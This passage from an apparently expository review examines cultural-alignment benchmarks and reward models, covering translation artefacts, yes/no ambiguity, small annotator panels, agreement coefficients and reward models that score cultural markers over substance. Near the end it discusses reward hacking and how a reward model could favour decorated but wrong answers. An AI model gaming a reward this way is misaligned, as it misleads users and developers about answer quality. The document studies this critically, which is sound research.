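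Within a language, models favoured countries with large populations. They did well for Brazil, Mexico and the United States, and badly for Honduras, Bolivia and Haiti. Arabic sets may have a similar problem, because a question with no country cue may get an Egyptian or a Saudi answer. In Kalahi, the language is almost enough to identify the intended culture, since few people outside the Philippines or Filipino families would ask in Filipino.

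When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", models still gave some American answers. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were the American answer. Naming the country therefore doesn't completely remove the assumption that a question is about the United States, so a score can still slightly understate what a model knows.

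Makers of paired-answer sets could write each question with and without a country cue and publish both scores. The score with the cue mainly measures knowledge. The drop in score without the cue shows how often the model assumes another country or hedges between several.

### What translation does to a question

The most obvious problem is a question about something that doesn't exist in the target country, such as BLEnD's question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. In a paired-answer set, both answers would be wrong. A model that has learned that China has no Thanksgiving would still have to choose between turkey and duck, and would score no better than one that has learned nothing about China. Mor-Lan and colleagues dealt with this by accepting "not applicable" as an answer, for example to "Who was the first president?" in a country that has never had one.

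Translation can also add or remove a country cue. In a question about Israel, the natural Hebrew translation of "parliament" would be *Knesset*, but that would reveal the country because the word refers only to the Israeli parliament. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore told their translators to use the general word. Names of people and places have the same effect. Branco and colleagues criticise a Basque set, BertaQA, for questions full of Basque names, which reveal the relevant culture.

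Mor-Lan and colleagues told their translators to use the more official phrase where dialects differ or, failing that, the dialect of the country with the most people. For a Portuguese question, that could mean Brazilian wording. This rule might push models towards large countries and so contribute to the preference the researchers found. The effect is probably small, since many of their questions, such as the one about the legal drinking age, would read much the same in every dialect.

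Register, or how formal the language is, is harder to preserve. English uses "you" for both a grandmother and a classmate, but a translator into Portuguese must choose among several forms of address. The choice shows how close the speakers are, which can change what counts as polite. ArabPref avoids choosing among dialects by translating into Modern Standard Arabic. But few people would use formal written Arabic to ask a sister what to bring to dinner, so the test provides little evidence of how a model treats people who write as they speak.

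Translated answers can also sound translated. This is a greater problem when only one answer in a pair does, because a model can then use the difference to choose between them. Suppose a native speaker writes the preferred answer in Filipino, and the dispreferred one is American advice about handshakes translated into Filipino. A model could pick the preferred answer because it sounds more natural, without knowing the custom, and still appear to have rejected a Western default.

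Even a perfect translation doesn't change what a question is about, so a question about American law is still about American law in Swahili. *Global MMLU* adapts MMLU, a widely used exam-style test in English. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe it as extending the test to 42 languages and labelling questions for cultural sensitivity. Evaluators can use the labels to score the sensitive questions separately and find out how much a total score depends on cultural knowledge. However, a good score on the sensitive questions need not mean that a model suits Swahili speakers, because showing that would require questions about Swahili speakers' lives.

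### A control for translated wording

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected plot summaries of 14 novels, one for each of 14 language-country pairs, and machine-translated each summary into the other 13 languages. Three people read each of the 196 resulting texts, and each wrote the moral of the story, giving 588 morals.

The researchers first tested whether translating the stories had changed how people understood them. Readers of a translation should have agreed with each other more than readers of the original if translation blurred cultural differences, and less if it introduced errors. The researchers measured agreement by the similarity of the morals and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

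This result is weaker than it sounds because only 14 of the 196 texts were originals. Each text had three readers, which makes three pairs of morals per text, so the originals supplied 42 pairs. The published statistics imply that similarity fell by about 0.03 under translation, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.015. The study could therefore have missed a translation effect several times larger than the difference between cultures it was designed to detect, which was about 0.01.

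Wu and Piper's second check is more useful to makers of paired-answer sets. They showed people two morals for a story and asked which better captured its lesson. Some morals came from the reader's own culture and some from elsewhere. Readers might have chosen the local moral just because the foreign one sounded translated, so Wu and Piper translated every moral into another language before translating it into the reader's language. Polish readers therefore saw a Polish writer's moral in translation, just as they saw a Brazilian writer's.

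Readers still slightly preferred morals from their own culture. They much preferred morals written for the story in question to morals written for a different story, and they preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. Natural wording is unlikely to explain the slight preference for local morals, because re-translation had removed most of that advantage. Re-translation may also have removed some real cultural content, such as the flavour of a proverb, so the true preference could be stronger.

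The control is less convincing for the comparison between people and GPT-4o. Wu and Piper used GPT-4o to translate all the morals that readers saw, and this may have removed more of what was distinctive in the morals written by people than in GPT-4o's own.

Test makers could check their pairs by translating both answers into another language and back, having a native speaker confirm that the meaning had survived, and running the test again. If a model's score dropped sharply, it had probably been relying on the wording. They could also check an LLM judge by asking it to compare a native answer with the re-translated version. Both versions give the same advice, so a consistent preference for either would be about style.

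### Why translate at all

Shared questions make scores comparable across languages, which is why Global PIQA has a translated part. Wu and Piper's design has the same advantage. Every story exists in every language, so one group of readers can't appear gloomier than the others just because it read a gloomier novel.

LocQA shows how to get this benefit with less damage. Mor-Lan and colleagues translated 44 questions into 12 languages, but instead of translating the answers, annotators looked up the right one for each of 49 combinations of language and country, giving 2,156 answers. A second annotator checked both the translations and the answers. The finding that models give the American answer about twice as often as expected depends on being able to ask the same questions in different languages, such as Korean, Hindi and Spanish.

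LocQA is limited to questions that translate easily. Most are about laws and public facts, such as the legal drinking age, electric plugs or the shape of a stop sign. None tests manners, as Kalahi's question about the grandmother's hand does, so a model could do well on LocQA and still give rude advice about a family gathering.

Researchers can also reduce the risk that one bad translation spoils an item. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, a study of moral judgement, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) made four machine translations of each story and used two in rotation. An automatic check flagged 184 translations, and the researchers removed 71 after reading them. They wrote the questions about the stories separately in each language instead of translating them.

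For paired-answer sets, the best compromise might be to give native speakers of each language the same situations, such as "a child greets an older relative at a party", and have them write their own question and both answers for each. The items would not be equally difficult, so small score differences between languages would still mean little. But evaluators could at least compare models on the same part of life, without using questions that don't fit the local culture, such as questions about Thanksgiving in China.

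### How the form of the answer changes the result

The same question can give different results depending on whether a model writes freely, picks an option or answers yes or no. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how well three models' answers matched documented behaviour in 75 countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much better the answers matched for five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) than for the other 70.

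| Model | Writing freely | Choosing an option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemma | 26.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen | 23.6 | 11.2 |

Gemma appears to treat all these countries about equally on multiple-choice questions, but its written answers show the largest bias of the three. Multiple-choice questions supply customs that a model would not have mentioned on its own, so they can miss a bias that users would encounter.

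The instructions given with a question also affect the answer. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines which country's rules models apply when a question names no country. Without added instructions, models often left the matter open or covered several countries. When told to give a single answer, they more often committed to one country, but the link between the language of the question and the chosen country stayed the same. Such an instruction therefore makes a model's existing assumption easier to see.

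Yes/no questions are risky in a multilingual test. Huang and colleagues collected 1.1 million replies in six languages from eight models, which were asked about up to 105 short moral stories. The stories are not about particular cultures, but the problem with yes/no questions would affect any test that asks whether conduct is acceptable.

In one condition, models had to begin their sentence with yes or no. A fixed rule then classified each reply by its opening word alone, while an LLM judge classified it by the whole sentence. The two classifications differed for 3.3% of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

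The models' judgements about Finn stayed the same after negative questions, but the meaning of "yes" changed. The full sentences they gave after these questions closely matched their judgements in free answers, with a correlation of 0.94 across stories. In English, "yes" after "Wasn't it wrong?" normally means that it was wrong, but in some languages "yes" can mean that it was not wrong.

For questions of this form, the models' opening words followed the usual English convention 97% of the time in English and 21% in Chinese. If a translated item asked "Isn't it rude to shake your grandmother's hand?", a model could hold the same view in both languages but say yes in one and no in the other. An evaluator who counted only the first word would mistake this difference in grammar for a cultural one. Even in English, the models followed the convention only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree?"

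Plain questions have a smaller bias. Models tended to answer no, so they were about 22 percentage points less likely to judge an act wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" than when asked "Was it right?" Evaluators can largely cancel this bias by asking both versions and averaging the results. Its size varied with both model and language, so a comparison that used only one version could rank models wrongly.

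Letters that stand for full statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", avoid the ambiguity about "yes". Even with this format, models slightly favoured the second option and the option that repeated a word from the question. Swapping the order of the options controls only for the preference for the second one. In a paired-answer test, the question should therefore not share a distinctive word with just one of the answers. If it asks about "respect" and only the preferred answer contains that word, a model may choose that answer because it repeats the word.

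Value surveys raise similar doubts about reliability. *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, calls the evaluation of cultural alignment in language models unreliable. Branco and colleagues cite it in arguing against judging models by survey statistics. A paired-answer test with a concrete situation is less vague than a survey question, but its makers still have to show that a model gives the same judgement when they reword the question, swap the answers or let it reply in its own words.

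## Studies of annotators: whose preference is recorded

In most of these sets, a handful of people decide which answer is preferred, sometimes only two or three for a whole country. Their judgments depend on who they are and on what the makers asked them. Makers often publish an agreement coefficient as evidence that these judgments are reliable, but annotators can also agree because they are alike or because the wrong answers are obvious.

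### Four meanings of "preferred"

An annotator who prefers an answer may mean that they would do what it describes (own choice), that most people in the culture in question would do it (common practice), that people in that culture think it right (propriety), or that it would serve the person asking best (benefit).

All four give the same answer to the grandmother's outstretched hand, which is to touch it to the forehead. They differ in Kalahi's item about a wake, where an adult who is close to the people there sees guests gambling and is invited to join. The best answer is to join in, to show solidarity with the bereaved. The three dispreferred answers are to decline or to tell the gamblers to stop. Someone who dislikes gambling might decline while knowing that most guests play and that the family welcomes it. For a user with gambling debts, declining would be the best advice whatever the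 custom.

Two of the three Filipinos who validated Kalahi did not choose the best answer for this item. Montalan and colleagues suspect that the validators' personal opinions of gambling influenced their choices, although they had been asked what an average Filipino would do. If so, the instruction failed to keep their own preferences out. Otherwise, they may have thought that the average Filipino would decline, in which case the label itself is doubtful. Because validators answered only one question per item, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

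Kalahi also mixes meanings. It defines the best answer as the most helpful and least harmful one, which sounds like benefit, but its validators judged common practice. The other sets lean towards propriety. Guo and colleagues had CARE's annotators rank replies by cultural appropriateness, and Liang and colleagues had ArabPref's annotators check whether each behaviour was really preferred or discouraged in the country. A model could therefore score well on one set and badly on another even if it had learned as much about one culture as the other.

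### The parent with a sick child

The conflict is most serious in Kalahi's question from the parent who is not rich and whose eight-year-old has severe flu. Montalan and colleagues judged the hospital advice from Llama 3.1 8B culturally irrelevant. The model also suggested calling local health services that might be able to give medicine. Gemma 2 9B recommended rest, plenty of water and soft, nutritious food, and they judged that reply relevant.

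There is a good case for these labels. The parent said money is short, and advice they can't afford to follow doesn't help them. Montalan and colleagues point out that many Filipino families are not fully covered even in public healthcare. Llama's advice is also what a model might tell a parent anywhere, and it doesn't reflect the country or the parent's lack of money. Most children with flu recover at home with rest and fluids, so Gemma's advice is not a dangerous folk remedy.

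But the parent said the flu was "severe", and a child with severe flu can become dehydrated or develop pneumonia. The parent needs to know which signs mean the child should see a doctor, even if the family has little money. Kalahi's definition of a harmless answer leaves out medical harm.

It's also not clear that a family that stays at home because it can't pay is following a custom. Montalan and colleagues explain the choice mostly by price, and uninsured parents in the United States may stay at home for the same reason. Changing "I am not rich" to "I am rich" could help check this. If going to the hospital then became the fitting answer, the item would mainly test whether a model takes account of money, which is worth testing but isn't knowledge of Filipino culture. Montalan and colleagues also say that most households prefer home remedies and alternative treatments, which would be closer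 to a custom, but they cite no survey.

The label seems defensible as a prediction of what many families would try first, but it is a poor guide to what a chatbot should say. It is even worse for training, because a developer who trained a model on this pair of replies would teach it to steer poorer parents away from doctors.

A better preferred answer would explain how to care for the child at home, list the signs that mean the child needs a doctor, and name the cheapest place to find one. Llama's suggestion to call local health services partly covered the last point. The dispreferred answer could then recommend going straight to an expensive private hospital, which ignores what the parent said about money.

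Disagreements like this may be fairly common. In a separate check, six native speakers, in two groups of three, rated 240 replies from four models. They judged almost all the replies legal and inoffensive, but far fewer passed on "cultural actionability", which is close to Kalahi's definition of a helpful answer. The pass rate ranged from 25% for Qwen 2 7B to 75% for Gemma. Qwen's replies often failed because they were garbled. Of Gemma's 60 replies, 59 were coherent but only 45 were actionable, so at least 14 made sense and still failed.

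### Asking the same people two questions

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) separated people's own choices from the norms they perceived by asking the same people about both. They recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each person read seven short situations from a pool of 63, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one.

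Every situation offered two actions, one that followed the local custom and one that followed a character's personal preference. In an example from the wider set, a diner at an American restaurant can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. Participants said what they would do themselves, and then what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The second question mixes what is proper with what is common, because it asks what the majority considers proper.

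The table shows how often participants chose the personal preference over the custom.

| Participants' country | What I would do | What most would consider appropriate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

The gap averages under two points across the five countries because positive and negative gaps cancel out, but about six if the signs are ignored. Brazilians gave themselves more freedom than they thought others would approve of, while South Africans and Americans held themselves to the custom more often than they thought necessary. Borah and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose the polite action even when they don't think anyone requires it. Someone building an evaluation set can't correct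 for the gap with a rule such as "people are laxer than their norms", because the direction of the gap varies by country.

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. With about 40 people per country and seven situations each, each question would have roughly 280 answers per country, and with that many answers only Brazil's gap is clearly more than noise. The actual number of answers may be larger, because Borah and colleagues report 4,098 valid judgements in total, while two questions on seven situations would give 2,800. They did find that the size of the gap varied significantly by country.

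These figures are also net differences, so the share of answers that changed can be much larger than the gap. If 20% of answers changed from custom to preference between the questions and another 20% changed the other way, the gap would be zero even though 40% of answers had changed.

The instructions told participants which action followed the local expectation, but between 19% and 41% still said that most people would consider the other action appropriate. Some may have doubted that the custom was real, and others may have thought that nobody would mind. Either way, a paired-answer test works only if the alternative is wrong, and the alternative to a documented custom isn't always wrong.

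Participants agreed least when the situation was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to see more variety in their own group than in others. A simpler reason may be that someone in Brazil who knows little about manners in Ukraine must rely mostly on the stated custom, so such annotators will tend to give the same answer. Under either explanation, close agreement can be a sign that the annotators are outsiders.

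### Who the annotators were

Most teams that build these sets recruit people who are easy to reach, often young, educated and comfortable in English. PRISM, a 2024 collection of feedback on conversations with language models, is the main exception among the sets compared here. According to Liang and colleagues, it links detailed preferences to the demographics and stated values of participants from diverse countries. Guo and colleagues list its conversations as English-language and about cross-cultural controversies.

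| Set | Who supplied or judged the answers | Who is missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Kalahi | Four writers, 17 focus-group members, three validators | People outside Metro Manila; anyone over 54 in the focus groups |
| Tuguesice-PT (Portugal) | Nine students aged 19 to 25, with a separate team checking | Older writers; writers who never went to university |
| ArabPref | 40 annotators, two or three per country | Most regions and communities within each country |
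| CARE | Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters, plus nine second raters | Most Arab countries |
| PRISM | Participants from many countries | People who don't write English |

Kalahi's focus groups covered several income levels, but 15 of the 17 members were under 35 and the other two were between 45 and 54. Nobody was around the age of the grandmother in the family reunion item, although much of Filipino etiquette concerns how to treat elders. The working professionals in the lowest income group were "lower- to middle-income", so families with very little money probably did not help decide what a poor parent should do.

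The nine Portuguese students instead wrote questions with a single factual answer. Their age affects which facts seem like common knowledge to them. All nine might think everyone could answer a question about a television programme from 2015, even though their grandparents could not.

Age may matter less for manners. Borah and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender on whether people followed a custom after controlling for country and other factors. But their participants all used an online survey platform, and older people who use one may not be typical of their generation.

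ArabPref covers its 22 countries less thoroughly than it appears to. It had 40 annotators, and two per country would require 44, so a few must have worked on more than one country. Liang and colleagues hired them through a professional language-services company. About 95% lived in their native country, and the rest had spent over 15 years in the region. They checked the pairs in English before anyone translated them, which excluded people who don't read English well. Two or three people also can't represent both cities and villages, men and women, and every religious community in a country like Lebanon.

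CARE had two main Arab raters for the whole Arab world. International students wrote its new questions on social norms and everyday commonsense, and Guo and colleagues had them search online forums for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". This is a good way to find customs that locals take for granted, but it will miss any that don't surprise foreigners or that students living abroad don't encounter, such as how to behave at a village funeral.

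The raters also didn't always know the answers. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers how many of the test questions they could answer immediately, without looking anything up. For social norms, the figure was between 87% and 100% in the three cultures. For cultural entities, such as particular dishes or works, it was 70% for the Arab questions, 50% for the Chinese and 17% for the Japanese. For language and proverbs, it was 20% for the Arab questions and 23% for the Japanese. Grading replies to questions that native speakers have to look up is closer to checking facts than to expressing a native preference, and a careful foreigner with good reference works might do it equally well.

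PRISM has the advantage of showing who made each judgement, so an evaluator can compare, say, older and younger participants. But Liang and colleagues note that it records individual preferences instead of a culture's norms. Someone in Mexico may prefer a reply because it is clear or because they share its politics, and neither reason is good evidence of what Mexicans consider appropriate.

Using few annotators is a problem even if they are typical. Suppose 60% of a country favours one answer and 40% the other. If the maker of the set picks three people at random and goes with the majority of them, the set will record the country's minority view as the preferred answer 35% of the time. With 25 people, this would still happen 15% of the time. Three people are enough where nearly everyone agrees, so small panels cause the most errors on items where the culture is divided.

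### What an agreement coefficient measures

Annotators sometimes agree by luck, and the more lopsided their verdicts are, the more often this happens. *Cohen's kappa* is a coefficient that corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if two annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

Liang and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 90.1% of ArabPref's preference pairs. Suppose that two annotators each rejected 15.25% of the pairs, the overall rejection rate, without looking at them. Both would accept a pair 0.8475² = 71.8% of the time and both would reject it 0.1525² = 2.3% of the time, so they would agree on 74.1% by chance. Kappa would then be:

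(0.901 − 0.741) ÷ (1 − 0.741) ≈ 0.62

When one annotator rejected a pair, the other would have accepted it about a third of the time. This matters because the check was meant to find bad pairs.

Even a kappa of 0.62 may be too high, because the rejection rate varied so much between countries. Two people who ignored the content of each pair, but knew that the Somali pairs were usually bad and the Egyptian ones usually good, would agree more than 74.1% of the time. If chance agreement is calculated separately for Somalia, Djibouti, Egypt and Bahrain, whose rates were far from the average, kappa falls to about 0.52. For Egypt alone, kappa is undefined, because when both annotators accept everything, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

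The published figures for different sets come from different tasks, so they are less comparable than they look. In the table, the values marked "about" are calculated from other published figures, and the two chance figures of 25% assume four options per question.

| Task | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalahi: choose the fitting answer | about 82% | about 25% | 0.761 |
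| ArabPref: multiple-choice questions | about 77% | about 25% | 0.693 |
| ArabPref: accept or reject a pair | 90.1% | about 74% | about 0.62 |
| CARB: quality check | over 80% | unknown | unknown |

The task with the highest raw agreement has the lowest kappa. Montalan and colleagues' validators disagreed more often than ArabPref's annotators did on pairs, but the validators were choosing among several answers, so they were much less likely to agree by chance.

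The agreement of over 80% that Zhang and colleagues report for CARB can't be placed on this scale. If the annotators were accepting or rejecting items and each accepted half of them, 80% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.6. If each accepted 90%, they would agree on 82% of items by chance alone, and 80% agreement would mean a kappa slightly below zero.

The choice of coefficient also affects the reported agreement. When Borah and colleagues had annotators check their situations, nearly every verdict was favourable. Raw agreement was 96.3%, but kappa can be close to zero in such cases because chance agreement is so high. They therefore used PABAK, a variant that always sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question, and obtained 0.926. PABAK would give ArabPref's pairs 0.80 instead of 0.62. Both numbers are correct, but comparing one set's kappa with another's PABAK is misleading.

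*Krippendorff's alpha* is a related coefficient that can handle grades as well as categories, and it penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Guo and colleagues reported alphas of 0.84 to 0.92 for CARE's grades. The second raters graded only 75 questions each, and there was only one second rater for Arab culture.

Guo and colleagues also measured how similarly the raters ordered the replies, using Kendall's tau, which was between 0.71 and 0.77. Ignoring ties, this means that raters disagreed about which of two replies to the same question was better about 12% to 15% of the time. Such disagreements are probably more common when the replies have close grades. Guo and colleagues avoided these close pairs in training by matching the highest-graded reply with the lowest.

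### Agreement on easy answers

None of these coefficients measures the quality of the items, and agreement can be high because the dispreferred answers are obviously wrong. For example, two annotators shown a preferred and a dispreferred answer in random order would agree 50% of the time by chance. They might agree 60% of the time on subtle items, where the dispreferred answer is plausible, and always on crude ones, such as a choice between touching a grandmother's hand to one's forehead and biting it.

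A set in which half the items are crude would have 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.6, while one in which 90% are crude would have 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.92. The second set has a much higher kappa but is nearly useless as a test of cultural knowledge. Kappa can't correct for this because it adjusts for agreement due to guessing, and the annotators weren't guessing.

The same effect probably explains part of CARE's high alpha. The raters graded replies from nine models of very different quality. In later tests on the Chinese questions, an LLM judge gave GPT-4o an average of 8.7 out of 10 and Mistral 7B an average of 3.5. Raters will agree that a good reply is better than a confused one, whatever they think about the custom. If all nine models had been equally strong, the raters could have judged the replies only on cultural differences and small differences in style, and alpha would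 almost certainly have been lower.

Quality control can raise agreement too. Liang and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions with known answers into the annotators' work and required at least 80% accuracy on them. This excludes people who click at random, but it can also exclude someone who knows the country well and disagrees with the makers about what is customary there. The remaining annotators will agree with each other partly because the makers selected them for agreeing with the answer key.

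Makers can learn more from the prompts on which annotators disagree. In Kalahi, all three validators chose the best answer on 111 prompts, two did on 31, and only one did on eight, including the wake. An evaluator could report a model's score on the 111 separately. A wrong answer on these prompts is good evidence that the model hasn't learned the custom, while on the other 39 its answer may match what some Filipinos prefer.

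### Designs without a single preferred answer

Some makers of evaluation sets have concluded that they should accept a range of answers rather than a single preferred one. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It has 48 short English conversations, each with five possible replies that say much the same thing in different styles. For example, when a child says that Grandpa's pie smells good, the replies range from "You must take a slice of it right now!" to "You may have a slice if you'd like."

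Three annotators from each of eight countries picked the reply that best suited the culture they grew up in. Havaldar and colleagues numbered the replies from 1 to 5 and calculated the accepted range for each country as:

mean ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If people's choices followed a bell curve, this range would contain the middle half of them. Suppose the annotators pick replies 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the range runs from 1.33 to 2.67. These limits round to 1 and 3, so all three replies count as correct.

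This allows for some disagreement, but it makes the test easy to pass. A model that guessed at random would be right 60% of the time on that conversation. The five models tested averaged between 49% for India and 64% for the United States. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western styles. They may be right, but the scores for different countries aren't strictly comparable, because a country whose annotators disagree more has wider ranges, which make its conversations easier. A random native speaker might not score much higher than the models, since by design up to half of a population can fall outside the range.

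The formula also handles a divided culture badly. If the annotators pick 1, 3 and 5, the accepted replies are 2, 3 and 4, so the test would mark two of the three annotators wrong and accept two replies that nobody chose. With only three annotators, it would be simpler and fairer to accept any reply that at least one of them picked. The conversations are also in English, so they can't test the honorifics and verb endings that convey much of the politeness in Japanese and Korean.

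*DiSCo* has 304 questions about food, family or leisure, each with four options from four different cultures, and it treats all the options as equally valid instead of marking one as right. It measures which cultures a model favours, and found the preference for British and American options described earlier. It counts an even spread across the 12 cultures as free of bias. This is debatable, because the questions are in English, and a model with no other information about the user might reasonably treat them as British or American.

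When the prompt names the user's location, there is again a preferred answer. Given this information, the six models chose the local option 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding an instruction to choose something locally appropriate and familiar raised this to between 50% and 66%. The models still did not choose the local option 59% of the time for Northern Nigeria and 52% for Ethiopia.

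The main weakness of this design is that it can't identify bad advice, because none of the options is bad. It also still uses a single answer for each country. One option represents all of Ethiopia, even though families there eat and spend their free time in different ways.

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with differences within a culture. They invented 60 users, ten for each of six cultures, including Afghan, Nepali and Vietnamese. They randomly chose which of the culture's values each user held, and from these worked out whether the user would follow, avoid or be neutral towards a custom, such as leaving medical decisions to one's elders. The model is given earlier conversations that show the user's habits but never state where the user comes from. It then answers one of 52 real health questions, and an LLM judge checks whether the advice suits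 that user.

With the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, gave suitable advice on 52% of the customs that users avoided and 6.5% of those they followed. Without them, the figures were 47% and 3.5%, so most of its success with users who avoided customs came from ignoring customs for everyone. When Varadarajan and colleagues told it which customs the user followed, it still took account of only 22% of them.

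This design makes the appropriate answer depend on the person, much as Kalahi's line about the asker's situation does, but it records no real person's preference. Choosing values at random can produce combinations that hardly anyone holds, and real Afghans might find some of the invented Afghan users implausible. Someone building an evaluation set could instead ask real people which customs they follow and what advice they would want, and record both answers together. For the parent with the sick child, that would mean asking parents with little money what they would do first and what they would want a chatbot to tell them.

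## Experiments that alter answers: cultural markers against substance

The Chinese user who asks what to give a friend's grandfather for his eightieth birthday could get another reply, which says to address him respectfully as Grandfather Li, wish him a life as long as the southern mountains, eat the longevity noodles and give him a handsome clock. This reply is superficially fluent because it gets the name, greeting and food right, but the clock would remind him of death. A reply that said only "Give him a sweater, not a clock" would look less Chinese but be far more useful.

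Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, warn that models can convincingly appear culturally intelligent when they are not, for instance by chatting fluently in a local language. They reserve the term "cultural fluency" for a combination of accurate knowledge, room for variety within a culture, and skill in fitting content and tone to the situation. The clock reply lacks accurate knowledge. An answer can also be factually correct but unsuited to the situation, for example if it recommends a lively birthday banquet to a family in mourning.

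### How a set comes to reward markers

One of CARB's published sample items shows how this can happen. The model must answer as a Japanese person and rate from 1 to 10 how far it agrees that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The preferred answer agrees at about 8, the value CARB records for Japan from the World Values Survey. This answer mentions Japan twice, along with bullet trains and toilet seats that wash the user. The three dispreferred answers are all complaints about technology, and none mentions Japan. A reward model could get this item right by choosing the only answer that mentions the country.

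Another sample item, about etiquette in China, is better in this respect. All four answers name China or the Chinese, and the model has to know that, according to CARB's source, people there consider a tip demeaning.

Suppose the preferred answer has more cultural markers in 60% of a set's pairs, the same number in 30% and fewer in 10%. A rule that picks the answer with more markers, and guesses when there is a tie, would score 75%.

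Training on such pairs is riskier still, because a developer can't tell from the pairs what the reward model has learned. Suppose its score for an answer is:

r = a × substance + b × markers

Here substance is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and markers is 1 if the answer has cultural markers and 0 if it doesn't. If every preferred answer has right advice and markers, and every dispreferred answer has neither, the two scores always differ by a + b. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so a model with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 fits the data as well as one with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. Their predictions differ only on other kinds of pair, and the table shows the probability that each model gives to people preferring the right answer.

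| Pair | Substance counts more (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) | Markers count more (a = 0.5, b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Right with markers, wrong without | 88% | 88% |
| Right and wrong, both with markers | 82% | 62% |
| Right without markers, wrong with them | 73% | 27% |

The second model would choose the decorated clock over the plain sweater, and nothing in its training pairs would have warned the developer.

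### CARB's altered answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in real reward models by altering CARB's preferred answers in four ways. They used 100 randomly drawn commonsense items for each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Their Chinese example begins with a claim that the Chinese value collectivism and close family ties.

| What they changed | The Chinese example afterwards | How the score should react |
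|---|---|---|
| The core cultural concept | The Chinese value individualism and personal space | Change a lot |
| The cultural label | "People" value collectivism | Change little |
| The language | The same answer in Spanish | Change little |
| The phrasing | The same claims in other Chinese words | Change little |

They tested ten reward models. Five return a number, so the researchers measured how much it changed. The other five write out a verdict, so the researchers measured the change in the log probability the model assigned to the answer given the question. This indirect measure had a rank correlation of between 0.53 and 0.69 with the models' written verdicts across CARB's four areas.

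Three of the ten models reacted strongly to the changed concept and only weakly to the other changes. One was a Skywork model, which scored highest on CARB among the five models that return a number. The other two were Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, the highest scorers among the five that write verdicts. The remaining seven models showed the reverse pattern. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Skywork model has 8 billion parameters and one of the seven has 13 billion.

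Two of the three "surface" changes affect more than the surface, though. An answer about "people" answers a question about China less clearly, and someone who asks in Chinese has good reason to mark down a reply in Spanish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points, but argue that a good reward model should handle a change of language because some users want one. Changing the language would also alter an answer's log probability for reasons unrelated to its quality. Rephrasing, the cleanest control, lowered scores the least.

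The more worrying finding is therefore how little the weaker models' scores changed when the concept did. A reward model that barely lowers an answer's score when "collectivism" becomes "individualism" fails to account for the answer's main point, regardless of how it handles Spanish. However, many Chinese people might dispute the generalisation that "the Chinese value collectivism", so replacing a suitable present with a clock would have been a clearer test.

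In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues translated answers into ten languages and scored each translation against the original question. The Skywork model was fairly consistent when the question was in Chinese, while two others favoured English. The researchers suspect that each model favours the main language of its early training. If so, an answer's language can act as a marker, and a judge trained mostly on English could undervalue good advice in Arabic.

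Zhang and colleagues also used one of the seven weaker models, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the reward model to train a chat model. The chat model's reward rose until about step 100 and then fell, as did its score on a separate culture test, while its replies became more random. This looks more like unstable training than *reward hacking*, as Zhang and colleagues call it. In reward hacking, a model learns to get high reward without doing the task, so the reward normally keeps rising while the real quality falls. Nobody has yet shown with this set that a chat model learns to add markers for reward, although that would be a natural result of training with a reward model that favours them.

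### Making the reward model write its criteria first

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues developed *Think-as-Locals*, which trains reward models to write out weighted criteria and compare the two answers against them before choosing. The model gets +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. A second reward depends on how much its written reasoning raises the probability it gives to the correct choice, compared with choosing straight away.

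The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. M-RewardBench is a translated test of general abilities such as chat, safety and reasoning.

| Base model | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% |
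| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 65.8% |

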